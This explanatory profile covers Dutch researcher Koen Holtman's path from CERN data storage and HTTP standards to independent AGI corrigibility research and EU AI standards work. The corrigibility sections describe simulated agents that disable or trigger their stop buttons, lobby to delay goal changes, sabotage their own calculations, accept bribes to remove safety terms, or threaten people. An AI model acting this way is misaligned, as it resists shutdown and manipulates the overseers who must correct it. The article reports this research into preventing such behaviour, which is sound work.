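# Koen Holtman and Holtman Systems Research: from industrial computing to independent AI safety work

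## Holtman's career in computing before AI safety

Koen Holtman is a Dutch systems architect who has worked since May 2019 as an independent AI safety researcher, not employed by any laboratory, university or institute. Holtman founded Holtman Systems Research, a research company in the Netherlands, and helps write European AI standards, which are agreed documents that set out how to build, test or manage a product or process. Holtman's research is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Holtman defines in the guest biography for the Data Skeptic podcast episode *AGI Can Be Safe* as hypothetical future AI that can solve general problems at least as well as a human. The research is part of the alignment field, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. Much of the field's informal work takes place on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum,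 two linked websites where people post, debate and vote on research.

Holtman came to AI safety after about two decades in computing. The documented parts of that career involved data storage, web protocols and wireless devices.

### Eindhoven and the designer's PhD

Holtman studied computing science at Eindhoven University of Technology from 1989 to 1995 and then spent two years in the designer's programme of the university's Stan Ackermans Institute. Its final project grew into a PhD. Holtman did the work at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, with funding from CERN and the institute, and defended the thesis, *Prototyping of CMS Storage Management*, on 29 May 2000.

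Holtman's PhD was a designer's PhD, in Dutch a *proefontwerp*. The candidate designs something that meets the needs of a particular group of users, and must show an ability to work independently at a scientific level while doing so. In an ordinary PhD, the candidate does research to add to scientific knowledge. A designer's PhD may also produce new knowledge, as Holtman's did, but the users' needs determine which knowledge the candidate looks for.

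### The storage problem at CERN

The users were the physicists of CMS, the Compact Muon Solenoid, a detector that about 2,200 people at 145 institutes were designing and building for CERN's next particle accelerator. They expected to switch it on in 2005. Bunches of protons would cross inside the detector 40 million times a second, and a fast filter would keep about 100 of those events each second, at roughly one megabyte each. The detector would run for about ten million seconds a year, so it would record about a billion events, or one petabyte (a thousand terabytes) of data, each year for at least 15 years. The largest commercial database in a 1998 survey held 16.8 terabytes, about a sixtieth of what CMS would record in a year.

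Holtman worked on prototypes of the storage manager, the software layer between the physicists' analysis programs and the database, disks and tape robots. It had to deliver the right data quickly without the physicists having to know where the data was stored. This is hard because physicists narrow down their data in stages. They start with a huge set of events, discard those that cannot matter, examine the rest more closely, and repeat the process until perhaps a few hundred events are left. Each later job therefore needs a smaller share of the stored "objects", the CMS word for pieces of physics data.

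Holtman's colleagues in RD45, a research collaboration on data storage for particle physics, expected that reading only the objects a job needed would be the key to beating the existing systems. They thought the open question was whether Objectivity/DB, the commercial database they had picked, could look up the selected objects efficiently enough. Soon after starting, Holtman ran tests to confirm the idea. A job that read half the objects should have run about twice as fast as one that read them all.

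Reading fewer objects generally did not reduce the running time. With eight-kilobyte objects, the running time stayed flat as the share of objects read fell from 100% to about 20%, and began to drop only below that.

The problem came from the hard disk, not the database. A hard disk stores data in circular tracks on a spinning platter, and the reading head stays over one track while the data passes beneath it. If a job skips one object and needs the next one on the same track, the head has to wait for the platter to bring that object round, which takes exactly as long as reading the skipped object would have. Skipping saves time only when the gaps are so long that moving the head is quicker than waiting. For small objects the gaps have to be even longer, and Holtman expected the problem to get worse because manufacturers were packing more data onto each track.

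Holtman could find no published measurements of this effect on current disks, so repeated the tests on several machines. Thorough testing was also needed because the result was counter-intuitive, and colleagues would not accept design decisions based on it without what Holtman calls "overwhelming evidence".

Holtman dropped the planned prototype, which centred on selective reading, because it was now pointless. If skipping objects saves no time, the alternative is to arrange them so that a job has little to skip. The order of objects on a disk or tape is called their clustering, and changing that order, by moving objects or copying them into a new arrangement, is called reclustering. After reclustering, a job that needs a fifth of the events can read them in one continuous run, the kind of reading disks handle best. Holtman built a system that reclustered data automatically, without changes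 to the physicists' programs, and measured its performance on simulated physics workloads.

A second version was solid enough for other people to use, and it was the only production-quality software to come out of Holtman's PhD. He prepared it for a complete prototype of the CMS analysis system, which CMS planned to build by the summer of 1998 with automatic reclustering as a requirement. CMS postponed the plan, then cancelled it late that autumn because it did not have enough people.

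Holtman studied tape storage, the last part of the work, through simulation instead of building a full system. Tape cost about a tenth as much as disk for the same amount of data, but CMS expected to read from it at only 1 gigabyte a second, against 100 from disk. Reclustering data in the disk cache in front of the tapes often gave large speedups, but reclustering the tapes themselves gave little or no speedup under most of the conditions Holtman simulated. Holtman advised CMS to leave tape reclustering out of the first version unless programmers were very plentiful or the disk cache turned out much smaller than planned.

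The best-known figure from these years is a database writing speed, unrelated to reclustering. CMS had set a milestone of writing raw detector data into an object database at 100 megabytes a second, the rate at which the detector would produce it. Holtman and collaborators ran the test on a Hewlett-Packard supercomputer at the California Institute of Technology, using 49 disks, and sustained 172 megabytes a second. Holtman contributed the testing framework, some of the basic storage policies and experience from earlier scaling tests on the same machine. He acknowledges that the run taught the team little it did not already know and that its purpose was publicity. It was very successful publicity. Managers quoted the figure in high-level external reviews, and it appeared in at least two American funding proposals. The disk-reading result, which changed the design, is much harder to present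 briefly.

### Working through risks in cycles

Holtman's project used risk-driven cyclic prototyping, which CMS had adopted for its software as a whole. CMS worked in cycles of two to three years, and his project filled one of them, going through three smaller cycles in that time.

A small cycle began with a list of things that could go wrong. Holtman picked the most urgent risk that nobody else was already studying closely, turned it into a research question, and built and measured until the remaining risk was small compared with the other open risks. A partial answer was good enough because many other risks remained and the detector had a start date, whereas in pure science, as Holtman points out, work on a question is finished only when firm evidence supports the answer.

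The three questions were how to lay out physics data in the database so that the system could grow, how to use reclustering to speed up disk access, and how to reduce tape reading. Each question after the first built on the answer to the previous one.

Holtman could instead have written software for the experiments CMS was already doing on detector parts, but the needs of those experiments changed every year, too fast for a PhD. CMS could also have approved a fixed list of requirements at the start. That would have given Holtman a clear target and something definite to deliver, but it would have made surprises harder to adapt to. The project had two big surprises. The first was the disk-reading result. The second came when Holtman was looking for ways to save disk space while serving many users with different reading habits. Even very good methods turned out to be unlikely to improve any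 measure of performance by a factor of two, the project's threshold for pursuing an optimisation. Holtman stopped and spent the remaining time on the tape system.

This kind of work produces few visible results. Holtman writes that if it goes well, "nothing dramatic will happen in future", and that users seldom care about a disaster that has not happened yet. Nobody could reliably estimate how far the risk had fallen, because there were no similar projects to compare with. Holtman's conclusion that the project made CMS storage significantly less risky is therefore a judgement, although one supported by a lot of careful measurement. There were also risks that Holtman could not test for. By 1999 the kind of database CMS had chosen was a niche product at best, and the collaboration was already looking into building its own replacement.

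Unusually for a work on disk drives, the thesis also discusses politics. CMS made decisions by consensus among many institutes. Holtman argues that a software engineer in such a project has a professional duty to take part in the political side, because how people reach agreement strongly affects the technical direction. Holtman already had some experience of this from another setting where engineers have to reach agreement.

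### Web standards and RFC 2295

During the designer's programme, Holtman also worked on HTTP, the protocol that web browsers and servers use to communicate. A September 1996 draft, which Holtman wrote with Andrew Mutz of Hewlett-Packard, was already the twenty-third internal version (Holtman and Mutz, 1996). The finished specification came out in March 1998 as RFC 2295, in the Request for Comments series, which carries the internet's technical specifications.

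*Transparent Content Negotiation in HTTP* (Holtman and Mutz, 1998) deals with web addresses that have several versions of the same content. Its example is a paper that exists as an English web page, a French web page and an English PostScript file, a format for printing. Under the older scheme, the browser described its abilities and the user's preferences in each request, and the server chose a version. Sending a full description every time would be very wasteful, because it would be very long and only a small fraction of addresses have more than one version.

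In transparent content negotiation, the server instead sends a short list of the versions, with the format, language and quality score of each. In the example, the scores are 0.9 for the English page, 0.7 for the French one and 1.0 for the PostScript file. The browser compares the list with what it can display and what its user prefers, then fetches the best match with an ordinary request. A French reader's browser might well choose the French page despite its lower score. "Transparent" means that everyone outside the server can see all the versions. Sending the list adds an exchange of messages before the page arrives, so the browser can also send a few short hints that sometimes let the server choose straight away.

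RFC 2295 has "experimental" status. It describes a protocol for people to try out and improve, and its opening notice states that it is not an internet standard of any kind.

Apache, a widely used web server program, supported the protocol by version 1.3.4. *Content Negotiation*, part of the Apache 2.4 manual, still lists it, except for the part that lets a browser choose by individual features. But Apache uses the method only when a browser asks for it. *506 Variant Also Negotiates*, a web developer's article named after an error code from the specification, concludes that the protocol got very little adoption and is for practical purposes dead. The article acknowledges that this is one developer's impression. It is consistent with what happened at Apache, where server support was ready early but was of no use without browser support.

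The same article gives the design some praise for solving problems that the web still handles badly. For example, a cache, which keeps copies of pages closer to the reader, may now store a separate copy for each way that browsers phrase their preferences, even if the page has only two versions.

### Industrial research, 2000 to 2019

The next nineteen years are the longest and least documented part of Holtman's career. According to the Data Skeptic biography, Holtman has 20 years of experience in industrial research and development and 10 years in standards work. Holtman's author page at the Center for Data Innovation lists work as a systems architect in "several industrial R&D organisations". Neither source names an employer. The 20 years must be a round number or include the time at CERN, since only nineteen passed between the thesis defence and May 2019. It is also unclear whether the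 10 years of standards work include RFC 2295.

Patent Leaderboard, a website that ranks inventors, lists a Koen Johanna Guillaume Holtman as co-inventor on two patents granted to the Dutch electronics company Philips in 2017. This is almost certainly the same person, since the thesis gives his name as Koen J. G. Holtman. Both patents concern wireless docking, which means connecting a portable device to a docking station without plugging it in. One covers controlling an audio mixer in such a setup, and the other covers when the device should connect. As the European Patent Office's *Method and Apparatus for Configuration and Control of Wireless Docking* (2014) describes it, the device measures the strength of the station's signal and completes the docking once the signal passes a threshold. The threshold is preferably higher than the minimum needed for communication, so a phone need not connect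 just because it is within radio range of the station. A third Philips patent, which Patent Leaderboard dates to February 2016, is about guiding a user towards a good direct link between two wireless devices.

The first patent filing for the docking threshold dates from November 2011, so by about then Holtman was contributing to wireless research that Philips owned. Philips was probably the employer, since companies normally own what their staff invent, but a patent does not show whether an inventor was an employee, or for how long. It also does not show what Holtman did for more than a decade after the CERN thesis, or which job, if any, Holtman left in 2019.

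## The move to AGI safety research in 2019

Holtman quit a day job in 2019 to take a sabbatical, using savings to work for a while on interesting problems. That August, three months after starting the independent work, Holtman announced the first results on LessWrong in *New paper* (Holtman, 2019). The post, which describes the sabbatical, also lists internet privacy advocate among Holtman's earlier roles. Holtman chose AGI safety, it says, because the field seemed to have open problems that would yield to mathematical techniques Holtman happened to like. The post does not mention any alarm about AI.

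Holtman revised the paper *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) in April 2020, mainly to make the notation more familiar to other researchers, without changing the substance of the proofs.

### Why an agent would protect its off switch

The paper is about agents that maximise a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. Suppose such an agent runs a factory and scores points for every car it makes. If someone switches it off, it stops making cars and scoring points. An agent that can foresee this gains by keeping people away from the switch, even if it has no fear of death, because it can pursue its goal better while it is running.

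An agent also gains by preventing people from changing its goal. If it scores points for making petrol cars, it will make fewer of them once people reprogram it to make electric ones. People will want to make such changes, because the first version of a complex utility function will probably contain loopholes. An agent is corrigible if it does not resist when authorised people want to change its goals or switch it off. Holtman points out that corrigibility does not make the loopholes harmless, since people might not survive discovering one.

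Engineers can easily add an emergency switch to a self-driving car and make sure that nothing the car controls can damage the switch or block people from using it. They cannot protect a switch this way on an AGI that can build or take over new machinery, and Holtman considers any sufficiently advanced AGI with an internet connection capable of this.

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky had described the problem in the 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. They listed five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. It must shut down when someone presses the button, must not prevent a press, must not cause one, may build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands, and must otherwise do its normal job. The designs they examined failed, and they called the problem wide open. Holtman set out to meet all five requirements with a safety layer, an addition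 to an agent's design that changes the agent's incentives but leaves its main task in place.

### Paying the agent for being stopped

The main part of the layer is a balancing term, which builds on earlier work by Armstrong. When someone presses the button, the agent adds a one-off amount to its own score. In Holtman's design, this amount is V(N) − V(S). V(N) is the agent's expected score from then on if it kept its normal goal, and V(S) is its expected score under the goal that applies after a press.

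Suppose an agent gets 100 points if it keeps running and 10 if someone presses its stop button. There is a 50% chance that someone will press the button, and the agent can disable it by giving up 5 points. Leaving the button alone gives the agent an expected 55 points, the average of 100 and 10, while disabling it gives 95, so the agent disables the button.

When someone presses the button, the balancing term adds 90 points, which is 100 minus 10. The agent then gets 100 points whether or not anyone presses the button, so using 5 points to disable it or to cause a press would only waste them.

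| What the agent does | Expected score without the payment | Expected score with a payment of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 55 | 100 |
| Spends 5 to disable the button | 95 | 95 |
| Spends 5 to cause a press | 5 | 95 |

The compensating reward has to be the right size. With a reward of 70, leaving the button alone would bring only 90 on average, and the agent would disable it again. With a reward of 110, a press would be worth 120 in total, and the agent would gain by causing one. People would have trouble calculating the right reward before switching the agent on. If they waited until the button was pressed, the agent could try to influence their choice. Holtman adopted Armstrong's solution, in which the agent itself calculates the reward when the button is pressed.

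### The car factory

Holtman tested the design on a simulated agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, the people in this toy world decide they no longer want petrol cars and press a button. From then on, the agent loses 2 points for each new petrol car. Holtman suggests thinking of the button press as a new law against selling petrol cars, and of the points as profit margins.

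In any step, the agent can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the rest of its capacity to lobby for a delay to the button press. A setting called lobbying power determines how many steps of delay each round of lobbying adds. Without the balancing term, the agent lobbies whenever this setting is above zero. At a power of 0.5, it starts in the first step. At a power of 2, it lobbies in every other step from the sixth onwards, and the people never press the button. With the balancing term, the agent does not lobby at any of the settings shown, and the people press the button after step six.

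Holtman calls the simulated agent superintelligent, meaning only that it is as good as possible at maximising utility in its own universe. This is easy in a toy world because the agent can predict the future perfectly by running a copy of the simulator. All the runs in the paper's figures take less than two seconds in total on one processor core.

The simulations also showed a side effect. Before the press, the agent plans as if the press will never come, so it has no reason to maintain equipment it will need only afterwards. In one run, it could have kept its ability to make electric cars by giving up one petrol car, but it did not. Holtman added a sixth requirement, that the agent must maintain whatever it needs to behave acceptably after a press, and a penalty term to enforce it.

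### What Holtman proved

The central proof shows that the agent takes exactly the same actions as an agent with only the normal goal, including the maintenance penalty, before a button press, and as one with only the shutdown goal afterward.

The first part holds because the balancing term makes a future with a button press worth exactly as much as the same future without one, so presses make no difference when the agent compares its options. The second part holds because nothing the agent does after the press can change the balancing term, so the agent does best by pursuing the shutdown goal.

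These results hold in any universe that meets three conditions. The agent must always be able to keep its reward function (the part of its program that awards points at each step) intact without losing utility. The points must not depend on which version of the reward function the agent is running. The outside world must react the same way whichever version the agent is running.

The proof does not cover all six requirements. The payment makes the agent indifferent to a press, but indifference alone will not stop it from tampering with the button. In the example above, an agent that could disable the button without a penalty would score 100 either way, so it might disable it. In Holtman's simulations, the agent left the button alone when tampering reduced car production by 1% for one step. It had no preference when tampering did not affect production, and it either pressed or disabled the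 button when tampering raised production by 1%.

Engineers therefore have to make tampering difficult. Holtman suggests, among other things, a remote centre that keeps sending the agent signed permission to continue, so that people can stop the agent by stopping the messages. To defeat this, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key. The requirement about building other agents also rests partly on the expectation that an AGI would usually have reason to keep control of its helpers anyway, in case its plans changed.

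Holtman developed the simulator, the mathematical model and the proofs together. This helped when Holtman could not complete the proof without the third condition, and so asked whether an agent might gain by making that condition false. An agent can gain by building a device that sabotages electric car production only if it detects the pure shutdown goal running inside the agent. That goal never runs in the real agent, which keeps its combined reward function after a press, but it does run in the imagined future that the agent uses to calculate V(S). In the example above, if the device lowered V(S) from 10 to 0, the balancing term would rise to 100 and a press would be worth 110 in total. Holtman called this virtual self-sabotage, reproduced it in the simulator and designed a more complicated balancing term that prevents it.

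The work with the AGI simulator somewhat resembles the cycles of building and measuring at CERN, where Holtman had also used simulation to study tape storage. But at CERN, a test on a real disk could overturn the plan. The AGI simulator runs the same model that the proofs describe, so it can expose mistakes in the mathematics but cannot show that a real AGI would fit the model. Holtman suggested that someone else rebuild the simulator from scratch as a further check.

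### Weasels and cats

The paper's abstract limits the result to "non-hostile universes". Holtman illustrates the limit with two animals. One of them, the Unstoppable Weasel, gets into the agent's computer and chews the wiring, which scrambles the reward function, so no design can be corrigible in a universe that contains it.

The Bribal Cat offers the agent free petrol cars if the agent removes its own balancing term. In the simulations, the agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then starts lobbying. When Holtman tried a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function, the agent refused 5,004 cars but accepted 5,006. With a very large penalty, the agent might spend enormous resources protecting its reward function from giant meteorites, or give in to anyone who made even a barely credible threat to alter it.

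### Is this corrigibility?

The earliest objection came in the comments on *New paper*, from a co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper about AI systems that acquire their own goals during training. The commenter doubted that people could choose an agent's utility function so precisely. Even with a perfect balancing term, a trained system might not learn to behave as the term requires.

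Holtman agreed that training could lose some of the layer's effect and preferred to add the layer to the finished agent, but admitted that it was unclear whether or how this could work for a neural network. The commenter replied that a trained system might be too opaque for anyone to add the layer afterwards. This is a serious gap because today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and nobody writes their goals down as a function that an engineer can edit.

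In 2021, Yudkowsky, who had not yet read the paper, wrote on the Alignment Forum that it would be very surprising if it lived up to its abstract. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had read about six pages, agreed. Turner objected that Holtman had proved a formal property and called it corrigibility, a name for something much broader. In the ordinary sense, a corrigible AI would accept that its motives might be flawed and defer to people for that reason. Turner also asked how an agent could tell a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it.

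Holtman replied that Turner's description of the proof was broadly correct, and that the paper claimed only a set of defined properties under stated conditions. The layer could lower the risk of failure but not remove it. Any press, even by a rock, was supposed to stop the agent. Holtman did not trust machine learning to tell people from rocks in every emergency, so he accepted an occasional accidental stop.

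Turner reasonably doubted that the abstract was so modest. It describes a layer that "adds corrigibility to arbitrarily advanced utility maximizing agents", which most readers would take as a claim about real machines. Holtman had assumed that researchers would understand "corrigibility" as the 2015 list of requirements. By late 2019 it was clear that they used the word in many different ways, and Holtman largely avoided it in later papers.

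### From a stop button to a wider agenda

Holtman had already found a weakness in the list of requirements. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020), whose first part is a conference paper, replaces the stop button with an input terminal. People can use the terminal to change the agent's goal as often as they like while it runs, and a balancing term compensates the agent for each change.

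In a new version of the car factory, people who find that the terminal does not work will eventually attack the factory and disable its petrol car machinery. The terminal does work, but the agent calculates its compensation for the update by imagining a future in which it ignores the update and keeps building petrol cars. The attack makes that future less valuable, so the compensation is too small and the agent gains by delaying the update. Holtman found that the agent lobbied at lobbying powers from 0.4 to 0.8, but not at 1 and above, where it could delay the attack for long enough in the imagined future. An agent can therefore pass every test on the list and still manipulate people.

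The same paper uses the term "bureaucratic blindness" for the agent's habit of planning as if its goal will never change. Holtman compares it to a government agency that keeps granting solar panel subsidies until the day the policy ends, even when its staff know that the subsidies do not work. This keeps the people who set the policy in control, but it is wasteful. In one simulation, just before the update, the agent stops making cars and builds extra petrol car machinery that it never uses. How much performance an agent must lose to be corrigible is still an open research question. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, reports that existing work offers no goals that are both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives, and proposes a method meant to avoid the loss of performance.

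*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, January 2021) describes an agent designed to plan as if its stop button does nothing, without a compensating reward to produce that behavior. The agent learns a model of the real world and uses it to build a second, deliberately inaccurate model in which the button has no effect. It finds the best action in the second model and takes that action in the real world. Because pressing the button changes nothing in the model it plans with, the agent has no direct reason to prevent a press. Holtman adds two automatic stops, one after a set time and one if the agent's expected score rises so high that it may be gaining power too fast for people to keep up.

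An agent can still have indirect reasons to block the button. For example, an agent whose goal is to produce paperclips might plan to threaten people into making them, and its threats would work better if it first blocked access to the button. Holtman concludes that no technique can provably reduce such risks to zero, and that a powerful agent needs several independent safety mechanisms so that they are unlikely to all fail at once.

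Yudkowsky doubted that a deliberate error of this kind would last. Yudkowsky argued that it is easy to build a simple AI that believes 2 + 2 = 5, but that it will probably start to act as if the answer is 4 if people then make it much more intelligent. Holtman answered that the error was far narrower, since it concerned only the shutdown mechanism inside the agent's own computer. The designer could also build the agent so that it never used what it learned about its own workings to make plans. This answers the objection for an agent built to Holtman's design, but not for an AI whose way of planning emerges from training, which is the case Yudkowsky had in mind.

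In December 2021 Holtman published *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, which shifts the focus from how to build a safer agent to what society should demand of AI. He had already touched on this in the 2019 paper, where he asked who should be allowed to press the stop button when an agent exploits a loophole that is profitable for its owners, and left the answer to policymakers.

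## How the work is paid for and what the company is for

In June 2025, six years after Holtman began the work on sabbatical, Holtman's LessWrong profile still described it as self-funded, meaning Holtman pays for it personally, without a grant or an employer. The profile gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how long the money will last or whether Holtman also does paid work.

In the same profile, Holtman reports taking part in AI standardisation under the name Holtman Systems Research. The podcast Data Skeptic introduced it in 2023 as a research company, but Holtman's biography on the episode page does not mention it. The profile is probably more reliable, since it is in Holtman's own words. Neither source gives the company's founding date, legal form, number of staff, services or clients, so it could be a business with customers or just a name Holtman uses on a committee.

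### Other ways to pay

Self-funding leaves the choice of problem entirely to the researcher. Holtman needed nobody's approval to work on off switches in 2019, or to move later towards asking what society should demand of AI. But a self-funded researcher goes without a salary and alone bears the risk of running out of money.

A grant would cover some of that cost, but the researcher would have to spend time on applications and reports. A funder would also have to agree in advance that the problem is worth solving, and Holtman's liking for the mathematics would not have been a strong reason to fund the work.

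The EU also pays for standards work, but much of this money is out of reach for someone working alone. It funds four organisations that represent consumers, small firms, the environment and workers in the writing of standards. According to the European Commission, the average yearly grants are €1.37 million for the consumer group ANEC, €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). These grants cover all their standards work, not only AI. Even with this funding, the four struggle with how long the processes take and how much it costs to take part.

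Individual experts can get fellowships from StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project. Its page on the AI risk management standard, *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, lists two fellows, Christian Grafenauer and Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug, both convenors (group leaders) from Germany. It does not list Holtman.

James Gealy, like Holtman an experienced engineer who changed fields, came to the same standard through a job at a nonprofit. Gealy spent fifteen years in the American and European space industries and is now head of standardisation at SaferAI, according to the OECD's contributor page *James Gealy*. A job like this normally comes with a salary and time for standards work during office hours, but the employer decides what the work is, and few employers would have paid Holtman to spend the first two years on proofs about a simulated car factory.

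Consultancy can fund research between assignments, but client work leaves less time for research. A consultant who also writes standards may have clients with a stake in those standards.

### How Europe makes an AI standard

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, bans some practices and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. Since 1985, EU product laws of this kind have set only essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. Article 9 of the AI Act, for instance, requires risk management, and a standard is supposed to explain how to do it.

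The Commission starts the process by sending a standardisation request to the European standards bodies, which for AI are CEN and CENELEC. Both are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. They set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent its first request in 2023, before the EU had adopted the Act, and replaced it with a revised one in 2025.

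National bodies appoint the experts, who write the drafts in working groups. A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body, and then to a vote of the national members. The Commission checks the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard has legal effect as a harmonised standard only after this citation. A firm that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", so the authorities initially assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament or a member state can still object after the citation.

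An individual who wants a seat on JTC 21 must therefore go through a national body. Holtman joined the committee in November 2022, before the first request, to work on AI risk management. An ETUC newsletter for the committee lists Holtman's country as the Netherlands, so the Dutch standards body probably appointed Holtman.

Seven Commission officials observe JTC 21 but do not vote or write any of the text. In February 2025 the Commission had about a dozen officials review all the drafts, and they found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope, and how the standards fitted together. The committee's meeting in Stavanger in May 2025 drew more than 160 participants, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Reaching agreement in a group that large takes the kind of political work that Holtman had defended in the CERN thesis.

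### Holtman's part in the risk standard

The clearest public record of Holtman's work on the committee is a guide to writing for its planned Risk Catalogue. In spring 2024 the working group on risk management was planning the catalogue as an annex that would list things that can go wrong with AI, the harm they can do and possible measures against them. The group was drawing on PLOT4ai, a library of AI threats by the privacy engineer Isabel Barberá. Holtman's guide advised newcomers who wanted to add to the catalogue on writing in the language of standards, as ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that May.

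CEN and CENELEC do not let working documents leave the bodies involved in the work, but committee members could share the guide freely with outside experts. Those experts could then write suitable material together without seeing the draft, and pass it to a member to submit.

The May 2026 draft standard has an annex with examples of hazards and the harm they can lead to. The annex fills about five of the draft's 71 pages and partly overlaps with the planned catalogue. The foreword credits the committee as a whole, so readers cannot tell what Holtman contributed to it.

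In 2024, JTC 21 declined to write the standard jointly with the international standards bodies ISO and IEC because of what ETUC's September 2024 issue called the specific European context. The Commission was more concrete when it later rejected a different international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a basis for the Act's rules on quality management. It found that "risk" had fundamentally different meanings in that standard and in the Act. The European risk standard covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and explicitly excludes risks to the organisation itself.

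### When experts cannot agree

Holtman has used the committee's way of working to answer a common worry about AI safety standards, which is that nobody knows how to verify that a sufficiently powerful system is safe, and experts do not even agree on what evidence would be enough.

Holtman answers that the experts do not have to agree. Suppose a standard is meant to define a certain level of safety, but the experts cannot agree on any evidence-based way to check whether a type of system reaches it. The finished standard will contain no method by which such a system can comply, usually without saying so explicitly. If the law requires firms to comply with the standard, they can never sell the system in the EU or let it interact with people there over the internet.

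On this view, the most dangerous systems are the easiest to deal with. When a technology is well known to make systems wildly unpredictable, experts will usually agree quickly that they cannot define a test for them. Holtman accepts that deciding when other systems are safe enough is complicated, with or without a standard.

Holtman points out one obvious gap in the argument, which is that the AI Act does not force anyone to follow a harmonised standard. Firms that cannot comply with one have several other legal options, although Holtman maintains that none lets a firm avoid all expert scrutiny.

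Slides in the Council of the EU's *Complying with AI Act requirements* (2025) likewise describe the standards as something companies can use to help them comply. A firm that does not use them loses the presumption of conformity and must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements. How much outside scrutiny this brings depends on the product. Under Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024, providers of most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring and exam scoring, assess their own systems and do not need an outside body's approval. Holtman's argument is weakest here, because the only experts to examine such a system before it goes on sale may be the firm's own, although authorities can still investigate later.

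Article 41 of the Act also allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if the standards are missing or inadequate. The Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so, but that it would reconsider if the finished standards failed its checks. It might publish guidance in the meantime. Firms might therefore still have an official method to follow if the experts deadlocked.

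### A standard without a risk limit

The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, also weakens Holtman's argument, which was about standards that define a level of safety. According to the draft's scope, published in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

A firm that sells software for sorting job applications, for example, has to describe what the software is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it, then list the ways it could cause harm, such as by unfairly rejecting a group of applicants. It estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, and compares the result with its own criteria. It takes steps to reduce the risk, checks that they work, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. After the sale, it keeps collecting information and acts on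 new problems.

The committee can finish a standard like this without agreeing on how safe hiring software must be, or even on how to test each kind of AI, because it leaves much of that to the provider. If a provider set criteria that its system could meet, the system might be able to comply even if the committee's experts could not verify its behaviour.

The draft does limit the provider's choices, however. It has detailed requirements for setting the criteria, including separate ones for the overall risk that remains. Providers must also take into account the generally acknowledged state of the art, which does not necessarily include research that is still experimental. A firm that had no idea how likely its system was to cause a disaster would struggle to complete the risk estimate honestly. Part of Holtman's argument therefore still holds, but it now depends on the provider's honesty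 and on how closely anyone checks the work.

It is also unclear how much of this would apply to AGI. The standardisation request covers high-risk systems. The Act has separate obligations for general-purpose AI models, and ETUC's September 2025 issue noted that these began to apply in August 2025. The risk standard would matter for an AGI only if the AGI also counted as a high-risk system.

### The delay

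The draft went to public enquiry on 7 May 2026, almost fifteen months after the due date of 12 February 2025 listed by iTeh Standards. The site lists publication for 30 March 2027. Until then the text can change, and following it gives no presumption of conformity. The quality management standard, EN 18286, is further along. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists it as published in 2026 and the risk standard as still under development.

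Delays like this have also affected the law. The Act originally required most high-risk systems to comply from August 2026, and AI built into certain regulated products from August 2027, as the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, explained in 2024. In late 2025 the Commission proposed a package of changes called the AI Omnibus, which would tie the start to the availability of standards, with a latest date of December 2027 for the first group and August 2028 for the second. The EU has since adopted the Omnibus.

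A risk standard published in March 2027 would leave about eight months before the first of those dates. In that time, the Commission would have to assess and cite it, and firms would have to put it into practice.

### Who sits on the committee

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting, and that the public had a right to know whom the experts worked for, because harmonised standards become part of EU law. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September (Anjinho, 2025).

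The Commission replied that it did not have the affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The code of conduct also restricts what members may reveal about one another's identity and affiliation without consent.

The best available figures come from a questionnaire that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group sent out in March 2025. According to the Commission, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The figures do not settle the complaint, because a questionnaire covers only those who answer it, and a head count does not show who writes the most text or has time to attend every meeting. A large company can pay several people to do this work for years, while someone in Holtman's position may have to do it unpaid.

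The Commission also opposed applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude AI companies, and the committee would lose technical knowledge it needs. The Commission argued that drafts and minutes are not yet law, and that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. European Ombudsman Anjinho answered in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the EU's top court had ordered access to finished standards but had not ruled on the documents behind them.

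Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the summary of the decision, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and meaningfully reviews their work. But Anjinho made several suggestions for more openness, which the Commission does not have to follow. Two days later, the Ombudsman's office announced the outcome under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

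One of Corporate Europe Observatory's demands was that consultants on the committees declare their interests and name the clients they represent. This would affect small firms as well as large ones. If Holtman Systems Research does consultancy, it would have to publicly name any clients it represents on JTC 21.

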